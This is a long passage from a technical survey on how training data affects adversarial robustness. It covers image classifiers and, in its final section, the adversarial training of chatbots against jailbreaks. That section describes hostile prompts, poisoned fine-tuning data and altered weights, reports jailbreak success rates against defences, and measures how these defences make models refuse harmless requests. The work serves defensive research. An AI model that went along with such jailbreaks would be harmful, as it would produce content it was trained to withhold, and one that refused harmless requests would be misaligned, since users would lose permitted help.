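$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $h$ and $h_{\text{diff}}$ are the features from the classifier and the diffusion model, $g$ is a small network that maps between them, and sim measures the angle between the two results. The weight λ is 1.2. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and $g$, so they don't slow the classifier down.

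These are the CIFAR-10 results, with natural accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Standard recipe | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62%, 55.27% | 89.18%, 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12%, 63.35% | 92.32%, 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44%, 67.31% | 93.17%, 67.86% |
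| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a vision transformer | 2,000 | 94.35%, 71.31% | 95.13%, 72.03% |

From the top to the bottom of the standard column, robust accuracy rises by 16 points and natural accuracy by almost 10. But the rows also differ in network and training time, so not all of this gain comes from the extra images. Alignment adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy without generated images and 0.5 to 0.8 points with them. The smaller gain makes sense if the images and the activations contain some of the same information, since both come from the same diffusion model.

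Learning to handle noise doesn't explain the whole benefit. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million generated images fell to 62.62%, below the standard recipe's.

Generated images once seemed to add little on ImageNet, where they raised Gowal and colleagues' result only from 44.44% to 45.30%. Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3 encoders, pretrained on a huge set of curated web images, and trained them adversarially with and without 4 million generated images. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

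| Network | Generated images | Standard recipe | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91%, 49.40% | 74.53%, 51.77% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40%, 54.34% | 76.30%, 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75%, 51.62% | 76.23%, 52.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67%, 54.88% | 76.86%, 55.53% |

Generated images add 4.9 points of robust accuracy to one standard network and 3.3 to the other. So they help even a network already trained on far more real images than any generator could add. For comparison, the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey average 46.69% robust accuracy at the same budget.

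### Realism, volume, overfitting or easier examples?

Earlier researchers mostly attribute the success of diffusion images to their realism, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. FID comparisons partly support them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even the five-step EDM images, with an FID of 35.54, raised robust accuracy from 54.37% to 57.78%. Using the best available images added another 5.6 points, so realism matters up to a point. The last improvements in FID added very little at the scale of those experiments, but they could matter more with hundreds of millions of images if the scaling laws are right.

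Volume has a larger effect, and Wang and colleagues measured it with the network and the length of training held fixed:

| Generated images | Best AutoAttack accuracy | Final AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 generated images bring more than four fifths of the total gain in best accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the network's limited capacity. The gain also levels off because 400 epochs of training use only about 14 million generated images, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. Training uses each image about 14 times when the set has one million images, and rarely uses any image twice when it has 50 million. Removing this repetition raises best accuracy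 by about one point.

In the same table, robust overfitting disappears with enough generated images. Without them, the final network is nine points worse than the best earlier version, and with 500,000 there is no gap. Developers can already avoid the late fall by keeping the best version, but generated images also improved that version by more than eight points. They make longer training worthwhile too. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%, whereas without any, going from 400 to 800 epochs slightly lowered it.

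Other remedies for overfitting no longer help once generated images are added to the training data. Wang and colleagues tried five stronger ways of distorting training images alongside a million generated ones, and none beat simple cropping and flipping, not even a method designed for adversarial training. This suggests that the generated images had already solved the overfitting that these methods address.

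Certified defences provide independent evidence that generated images help. Certified accuracy counts an image only if a proof shows that no attack within the budget can succeed, so a weak attack can't inflate it. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certified accuracy fell as its networks grew larger, while natural accuracy kept rising. Adding generated images solved this problem. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

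Using more generated images helps largely because it reduces overfitting. A network that constantly sees new images can't memorise them, so it has to learn features that also work on the test set. How well those features work on photographs depends on how realistic the generated images are.

It is harder to judge whether generated images work because they are easier to classify. Huang and colleagues counted how many independent directions in its features a network needs to keep 99% of its natural accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while alignment without generated images raised it to 42. Huang and colleagues think the number may have fallen because diffusion images are easier to classify than photographs, as earlier work found. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also found that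 generators produce too many typical images of each class and too few unusual ones.

In adversarial training, that bias could be an advantage. Lee and colleagues got far better robust accuracy from the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 photographs than from the 10,000 hardest. In ordinary training, hard images are useful, and the evidence suggests that the bias is a disadvantage. Liu, Liang and colleagues improved ordinary classifiers by selecting generated images that were more varied but still realistic. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports gains from generating new versions of only the images that a network learns slowly, and finds that a lower FID doesn't necessarily help.

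Wang and colleagues think many of their generated images are hard to classify under attack, because accuracy on the training images falls as the generated set grows. But that accuracy would fall anyway once the network could no longer memorise its training images. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare generated images with an equal number of equally easy photographs.

The WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra web photographs in *Uncovering the Limits* scores 62.76% on RobustBench. Wang and colleagues got the same score with that type of network and 500,000 generated images. The generated images were less realistic than the photographs, but almost all of them were relevant, whereas many of the photographs didn't belong to any of the ten classes. This seems to have made up for the lower realism.

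A generator can also have too little real data to train on. Wang and colleagues trained an EDM on Tiny-ImageNet alone, and its images raised robust accuracy on that dataset from 21.56% to 23.40%. When they used an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, of which Tiny-ImageNet is a small part, robust accuracy reached 31.30%.

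## The cost in accuracy on unperturbed images

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unperturbed images. It reduced the natural accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. The ImageNet models Bunzel surveyed have natural accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for an ordinary reference model. Some of that difference comes from the reference model's design, but robust networks were still substantially less accurate when Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

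Better data can eliminate this drop in accuracy only if the training data causes it. Some theorists argue that the classification problem itself causes it, in which case no training set would help.

### The case that the cost is inherent

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one reliable feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

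In an example with $p$ = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is correct 99.9% of the time, because averaging shrinks the noise to a third of the signal. But an attacker who may change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can reverse the average, which is then correct about 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature, at +1 or −1, is far too large for this attacker to reverse.

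A classifier could combine both kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, any classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Improving robust accuracy can lower natural accuracy because an attack can make examples of one class indistinguishable from unaltered examples of the other. If an example of class +1 has a correct reliable feature, then after the attack that feature still points to +1 but its weak features point to −1. An unaltered example of class −1 looks the same when its reliable feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can get the attacked example right only by getting the unaltered one wrong. With $p$ = 0.95, the reliable feature is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong, so lowering natural accuracy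 by one point can raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes a standard type of linear classifier use only the reliable feature, while ordinary training gives it over 99% natural accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

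How much accuracy is lost depends on how often the robust feature is wrong. The simplified dataset of Tao and colleagues also had one strong measurement and many weak ones, but the strong one was correct 99.9% of the time, so relying on it alone lost almost no accuracy. In photographs, the robust features are most likely to be wrong when the image is ambiguous. The inherent loss of accuracy, if there is one, should therefore be larger on datasets with many ambiguous images.

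### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image datasets do not have this structure. They define the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single colour value, which is also how the usual attack budget works. An attacker can make two images identical by altering both only if the distance between them is at most 2ε. The table gives the smallest distance they measured between images of different classes, as a multiple of ε:

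| Dataset | Budget ε, with colour values from 0 to 1 | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4ε | 8.1ε |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8ε | 7.1ε |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0ε | 3.5ε |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36ε | 45ε |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though Yang and colleagues had to leave out a handful of images from the last two datasets, mostly very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

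If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfect for any attack budget below $r$. An attacked image is still within $r$ of its own class, so it is more than $r$ away from every other class. The classifier's scores also change gradually as the image changes, a property Yang and colleagues consider essential for robustness.

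The proof is sound, but it assumes that someone knows every possible image of each class. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, which are an extremely sparse sample of all possible images. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere, so large distances would be likely even if the classes came close together. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that people assigned to a different class, although each was within 8/255 of a photograph of the original class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images, but they reply that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. This is a good reason to expect any inherent loss of accuracy to be small.

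Their training experiments are stronger evidence. Like the network of Schmidt and colleagues, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did much worse on test images than on training images. Its accuracy under attack fell from about 93% to 43.51%. Its natural accuracy fell from 99.84% to 83.51%, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. The network could evidently represent a classifier that was accurate and robust on the training images, so the difficulty was in generalizing to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalization, and stresses the amount of training data.

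Yang and colleagues reduced the loss of natural accuracy by using dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the natural accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% natural accuracy, so some of the loss remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the natural accuracy of every robust method but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

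### How correct extra examples can do harm

If a perfect classifier exists, it is puzzling that training on correctly labelled attacked images can make a network worse on ordinary ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen when data is limited, using linear regression without label noise, where the true function is itself robust.

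In a small example of the kind they analyse, each input has three values, and the correct output is the first value. The training set contains one example, (0, 0, 1), with output 0. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method selects the smallest, which are all zero. Adding a second correct example, (1, 1, 0), with output 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 0). This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0.

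Whether this helps depends on the inputs the model will receive. Suppose all the values average zero and vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 10. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.75. The added example was correct, but the learner generalised badly from it. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the error would disappear.

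The theory predicts that adversarial training loses less accuracy on unperturbed images as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. It also suggests reducing this loss by keeping the robust model's predictions close to an ordinary model's on many unlabelled images. Robust self-training does this by using an ordinary classifier's predictions as labels, as Carmon and colleagues did. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model's natural error is no higher than the ordinary model's and its robust error equals its natural error.

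On CIFAR-10, it removed part of the cost. The extra images below are the 500,000 web pictures selected by Carmon and colleagues, and the attack is 20-step PGD:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The gap in natural accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both kinds of training used the extra images. Against attacks that rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training raised natural accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

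### What separates the three accounts

All three mathematical arguments can be correct, because they start from different assumptions:

| | Does a fully accurate and robust classifier exist? | Source of the cost | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | No, because the robust feature is sometimes wrong | The problem itself | The cost remains |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, because the classes are far enough apart | Training methods that generalise poorly | Not analysed |
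| Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes, because attacks never change the true label | Too few examples | The cost disappears |

Experiments on dataset size seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy shrank with more images. Work by Chen and colleagues may reconcile these results, because the gap in their Gaussian problem first widens and then closes as training data is added, if the attacker is weak enough.

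Later results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the shortage of data is the main cause of the lost accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, trained mainly on generated images, reached 93.7% natural accuracy, only 1.5 points below what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training. Ordinary networks have also improved since then, so some loss may remain, and it could be inherent. The large loss on ImageNet is weak evidence either way, because 29 of the 30 robust models in Bunzel's survey used no additional training data.

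### Why the gap closes on easy images

If ambiguous images cause much of the loss in natural accuracy, removing them should reduce it. Dong and colleagues tested this in the experiments where they removed images according to learning stability. They measured the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on the same images. The gap shrank steadily as they removed low-ranked images. When only the highest-ranked 10% remained, it had almost closed, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 adversarial training with PGD gave slightly higher natural accuracy than ordinary training. Removing images at random left the gap unchanged or widened it, so the smaller training set can't explain the result.

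A gap can close because the lower figure rises or because the higher one falls. Dong and colleagues' own results point to a fall in the higher one. Ordinary training learns more from the low-ranked images, so it loses its more useful images first. Adversarial training did not generally improve either. These are the changes after they removed the lowest-ranked 20% of CIFAR-10:

| Adversarial training | Natural accuracy | Change in natural accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
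|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 83.92% → 82.26% | −1.66 | +0.12 |
| PGD, budget 12/255 | 76.08% → 77.85% | +1.77 | +0.27 |
| TRADES, budget 8/255 | 81.73% → 78.16% | −3.57 | +1.17 |
| TRADES, budget 12/255 | 76.56% → 73.53% | −3.03 | +1.45 |

Dong and colleagues warn that removal "will inevitably cost standard accuracy" and should not compete with other methods as a defence. Standard accuracy did not fall in one of the four settings, but with TRADES, removal lowered natural accuracy by two to three times as much as it raised robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off by raising the weight of the robustness penalty in TRADES, losing slightly less than one point of natural accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained.

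Ramesh and colleagues provide figures for both kinds of training on subsets of the same size. The table shows how natural accuracy changes when easy images replace randomly chosen ones:

| Dataset and share kept | Ordinary training | TRADES | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 84.56% → 77.40% | 66.94% → 68.05% | 17.6 → 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 93.30% → 89.57% | 78.07% → 79.45% | 15.2 → 10.1 |
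| CIFAR-100, 20% | 55.06% → 53.12% | 34.72% → 39.12% | 20.3 → 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 73.76% → 72.01% | 47.54% → 50.25% | 26.2 → 21.8 |

On CIFAR-10, between 73% and 87% of the narrowing in the accuracy gap comes from the ordinarily trained network becoming less accurate. On CIFAR-100, more than 60% comes from the adversarially trained network becoming more accurate. Easy images therefore help adversarial training compared with a random subset of the same size. But most developers would otherwise use the full dataset, and compared with that, a smaller gap usually means that both networks are less accurate.

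The near-tie on the best 10% of CIFAR-10 is an extreme case. Ramesh and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 58% natural accuracy on the easiest 5% of CIFAR-10 and 77% on the easiest 20%. They rank images differently, but their figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy both networks lose by the time the gap closes. Their results also suggest that whether the gap closes depends on the ranking or the training method, because at 5% it was still about nine points on CIFAR-10, though it had shrunk to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100.

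Ambiguity may still contribute to the loss of accuracy. Dong and colleagues also ran their experiment with attacks aimed at a single class on an ordinarily trained network. Natural accuracy on that class fell significantly, but not when they used only high-ranked images. This fits their account of how ambiguous images do harm.

### Different images serve accuracy and robustness

The images that Dong and colleagues call low-quality are valuable for natural accuracy. Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, make this the basis of a method. They track how much probability the network gives to the correct class of each attacked training image, using a running average over epochs:

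$$c_i^{\,t} = \alpha\, c_i^{\,t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, p_y(x_i').$$

Here $x_i'$ is the attacked image and α sets how slowly the average changes. They call the 30% of images with the lowest scores accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest scores robustness-crucial. The accuracy-crucial images look confusing even to people, while the robustness-crucial images clearly show their class. The score correlates with other measures of difficulty, so the accuracy-crucial images probably overlap heavily with those that rank low in learning stability.

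Ge and colleagues tested what each group contributes by training a network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and, starting at epoch 50, changing the weights of the two TRADES loss terms for one group at a time. Raising the weight of the ordinary loss on the accuracy-crucial images from 1 to 1.5 clearly improved natural accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced natural accuracy. Making the same changes for the robustness-crucial images had little effect, because the network had already learned those images well.

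Adjusting the robustness penalty gave a better trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness. Reducing it on the accuracy-crucial images gained more natural accuracy, for a smaller loss of robustness, than reducing it on the robustness-crucial ones. Increasing it worked best on the robustness-crucial images. Ge and colleagues therefore keep every image and set its penalty weight by its rank, for example from 1 for the hardest image to 10 or more for the easiest. TRADES normally uses a weight of 6 for every image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their method gave higher robust accuracy at the same natural accuracy, and higher natural accuracy at the same robust accuracy, though they measured robust accuracy in these comparisons with 20-step PGD.

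They also tested the idea with AutoAttack on FastAT, a cheaper form of adversarial training that takes only one attack step per image. Here the step size rises with the image's rank:

| Dataset | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.13% → 89.22% | 38.94% → 37.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.47% → 61.29% | 16.93% → 16.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.72% → 61.03% | 9.64% → 11.92% |

The gains in natural accuracy are very large, but the baseline, FastAT, is weak. Its robustness suddenly collapses during long training, so Ge and colleagues had to use a version from before the collapse. With GradAlign, a one-step method designed to prevent this collapse, the gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller, at 0.5 points in natural accuracy and 2.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

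A theoretical result by Lee and colleagues also fits the division. In their model, an image is hard if its useful feature is weaker than the attack budget. Including more hard images in adversarial training raises natural accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. It lowers both on easy test images. Removing hard images should therefore reduce natural accuracy mainly on unusual or ambiguous inputs, and this loss may not show in average accuracy.

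### Classes that pay more than others

The cost also varies between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that accuracy differs between classes across a wide range of datasets and networks, and that adversarial training seems to increase the differences. It attributes them partly to the network confusing classes that share similar features. Giving weaker classes more weight in the loss reduced the differences but also lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes other methods that vary both the loss weight and the attack size by class, and proposes softened labels as an alternative.

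Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, tried adding information to the labels. Their labels describe both what an image shows and which operation altered it. With $K$ classes and $M$ operations, each label has $K + M$ entries. The class receives a weight of 0.97 and the operation receives 0.03, so the network learns to separate an object from what someone has done to its picture. They used these labels to adversarially train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 10 epochs, starting from an ordinarily trained network:

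| Training | Natural error | Spread of natural error across classes | Error under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 15.65 | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 17.78 | 70.32% |
| Adversarial, richer labels | 26.70% | 16.76 | 32.70% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the error rate, in percentage points. Adversarial training increased it by 2.1 points, and the richer labels reversed about half of that increase. They also removed nearly half of the added natural error. But most of the spread was already present after ordinary training, and a higher average error may explain some of the increase.

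The abstract reports a 53.5% improvement in adversarial robustness, which is the relative fall in error from 70.32% to 32.70%. This improvement is probably overstated. It implies 67% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, while the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey reaches 64% at 4/255. Amerehi and Healy did not test with AutoAttack, and their labels may have made PGD fail, as other training changes have done. The results on unperturbed images don't depend on an attack, so this doubt doesn't affect them.

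Their study also shows that some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from incomplete or incorrect test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if the photograph contains several objects. The difference in error between ordinary and adversarial training was 11.3 points with the original labels and 9.6 points on a version in which annotators had reassessed the labels and allowed more than one per photograph.

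### What pruning, relabelling and adding data cost

How much natural accuracy a developer should give up depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacked and all errors are equally serious, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{natural accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

By this measure, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison beats the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than 15% of inputs. When both networks train with the extra web images, the threshold drops to about 7%. In most systems, attackers probably alter a smaller share of inputs than that, though a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

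Pruning does badly on the same calculation. For Dong and colleagues' TRADES network with a budget of 8/255, removing the lowest-ranked fifth of CIFAR-10 gives a net benefit only if attackers alter more than 75% of inputs. With PGD training at that budget, the threshold is 93%. Larger networks may gain no robustness from pruning. Pruning can also make the classes less balanced, since some contain more hard images than others. Ramesh and colleagues kept the same number of images per class on ImageNet for this reason. Pruning makes more sense for a developer who can't store or train on the full dataset, because adversarial training on easy images from the CIFAR datasets usually gave better natural and robust accuracy than training on random ones.

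Relabelling need not reduce natural accuracy. Softened labels raised both natural and robust accuracy on two of the three datasets that Dong and colleagues tried. The main added work is training the teacher model first. Amerehi and Healy's labels do not require a teacher, but their network's error rate on unperturbed images was 5.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

Adding relevant images is the only one of these options that has produced large gains in both kinds of accuracy. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment, it raised natural accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points over adversarial training alone. But it requires more computation and a way to find or generate suitable images. Poorly chosen images can also reduce natural accuracy. Uesato and colleagues added 500,000 loosely filtered web images, which lowered it by 6.6 points, a larger loss than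 in any pruning experiment that removed 20% of the images.

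## Attack prompts, clean fine-tuning data and filtered pretraining in language models

Most of the evidence on data quality and robustness comes from image classifiers. An attack on a chatbot usually has a different aim, which is to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Attackers can try this in three ways:

- Hostile prompts: the attacker can only write to the finished model, and looks for wording that gets past its safety training.
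- Hostile fine-tuning data: someone slips harmful examples into a dataset that the developer then uses for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.
- Altered weights: the attacker has a copy of the model, or can fine-tune it through a paid service, and so controls the last round of training.

A defence against one of these threats can be useless against another. Adversarial training mainly addresses attack prompts, while most work on curated training text addresses malicious fine-tuning data and altered weights.

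### Adversarial training when the input is text

An image classifier should give the same label after a small change to the image. Someone attacking a chatbot can change the prompt as much as they like, including its meaning, so the chatbot should instead never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

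Text also makes the inner attack harder to compute. PGD changes its input gradually, but text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between one token and another. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this problem by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. The altered embeddings may not correspond to any real text, but training on them also protects against real attack prompts.

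Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use this loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta).$$

Here $x$ is the embedded prompt, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $y$ a harmful reply and $r$ a refusal. The loss is zero when the model is equally likely to give either reply, and log 4, or about 1.39, when the harmful reply is four times as likely. The attack raises this loss in 20 to 40 steps, and training then lowers it. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of $\delta$ (there is no equivalent of the 8/255 budget), so the strength of the attack depends on the number of steps.

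### Poor coverage and weak attacks

An adversarially trained chatbot may refuse a request that carries an elaborate, computer-optimised attack, yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. One is a weak inner attack, which fails to find the worst change near a training prompt. The other is poor coverage, which means the training set contains nothing like the prompt the model later receives. Earlier methods worked on the inner attack but kept a small, fixed set of prompts, even though robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

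Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, much as the best image classifiers train on images from diffusion models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily write a reply to a prompt but can't easily work backwards from a reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can start with a harmful reply and write prompts that would plausibly come before it.

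For the main experiments, Hu and colleagues took harmful behaviours from the training part of HarmBench, a public test collection, and generated 1,000 prompts for each. They ran every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had an automated judge score how harmful the answer was, and kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all. They then trained on these prompts with the embedding attack:

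$$L_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Bigl[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

$D$ is the set of harmful replies and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises the model for answering ordinary requests, $D_{\text{ret}}$, differently from the original model, $\theta_0$.

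Hu and colleagues also prove that a more faithful generator gives a better estimate of the true risk. Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that really lead to harmful replies, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over generated prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. For each harmful reply, measure the total variation distance between real and generated prompts, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. If this distance averages at most $t$, then

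$$|R - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2Mt.$$

If a quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$, swapping one distribution for another changes its average by at most $2M$ times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over the harmful replies then proves the result. For example, with $M = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2.

This bound, like the one Sehwag and colleagues proved for generated images, depends on a distance that nobody can measure for real data. It also assumes that training uses the generator's output without selecting from it. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes their distribution, so the bound doesn't cover the procedure that produced the main results.

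### What DAT gained, and against which attacks

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The table shows attack success rates (lower is better) for Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The last column shows the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, including an attack that repeated the plain request up to 1,000 times.

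| Training | Text optimised with gradients | Rewriting by another model | Random changes | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Circuit breaking | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
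| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. MixAT, the next best method after DAT, trains on both real attack prompts and altered embeddings. At least one attack succeeded on 77% of requests against MixAT and 36% against DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the figures were 75% and 18%.

The two sources of error seem to need separate remedies. Training on diffusion prompts without the embedding attack protected well against diffusion-written prompts but hardly at all against random changes to the wording. CAT did the reverse, and only the combination protected well against both.

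DAT's lead over MixAT comes almost entirely from its results against diffusion-written prompts, which come from the same technique that produced DAT's training data. On Llama3-8B, DAT did far better against these prompts, while MixAT did slightly better against optimised and rewritten ones. The test requests came from a different collection, so DAT did not simply memorise them. But the comparison did not include attacks using translation or the past tense, the failures that motivated the method. The results therefore show better coverage of one large family of natural prompts and only suggest better coverage of others.

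### Sixteen good prompts, sixteen bad ones

The most direct test of data quality in this work keeps the number of prompts fixed. From the 1,000 generated prompts for each behaviour, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best and another on the 16 worst. A good prompt was one likely to draw the harmful reply from the model before the new training. They adjusted the comparison so that the models complied equally often with harmless requests, and measured robustness as the share of requests on which diffusion-written prompts failed:

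| Training prompts per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 16 best | 78% |
| 1 good | 46% |
| 16 worst | 39% |

One good prompt did more for robustness than sixteen bad ones. Increasing the number of good prompts from one to sixteen raised robustness by 32 points.

This differs from the experiments on images, where removing the hardest examples could improve robustness, probably because of the labels. An attack on an ambiguous image can make its label wrong. In DAT, the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal however someone words it, so a stronger attack doesn't make the training target wrong. If a prompt fails even against an undefended model, training has little to correct.

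The experiment compares only the top and bottom of a ranking, so it doesn't measure how much better the best 16 prompts are than a random 16. The worst prompts may also be garbled or off topic, because the diffusion model's output varies in linguistic quality. In that case the experiment measures relevance as much as the strength of the attack.

### More refusals of harmless requests

For a chatbot, refusing harmless requests is the equivalent of losing natural accuracy. The XSTest benchmark measures this with harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. DAT lowered Llama3-8B's compliance on XSTest from 0.660 to 0.464, or about 20 more refusals per 100 requests. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's compliance from 0.748 to 0.464.

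The added prompts don't seem to cause this loss. CAT, which used no diffusion prompts, also scored 0.464 on Llama3-8B, and MixAT scored 0.456. Compliance stayed around 0.4 when Hu and colleagues varied the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16. Circuit breaking appears to avoid the loss, with a score of 0.672, but its training data included XSTest.

General knowledge suffered much less. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, was 0.638 before DAT and 0.639 after. A developer who tested only general knowledge would therefore miss most of the damage. Hu and colleagues could reduce the refusals by giving more weight to the original model's behaviour. When compliance was close to its original level, DAT was still about as robust as the earlier adversarial training methods.

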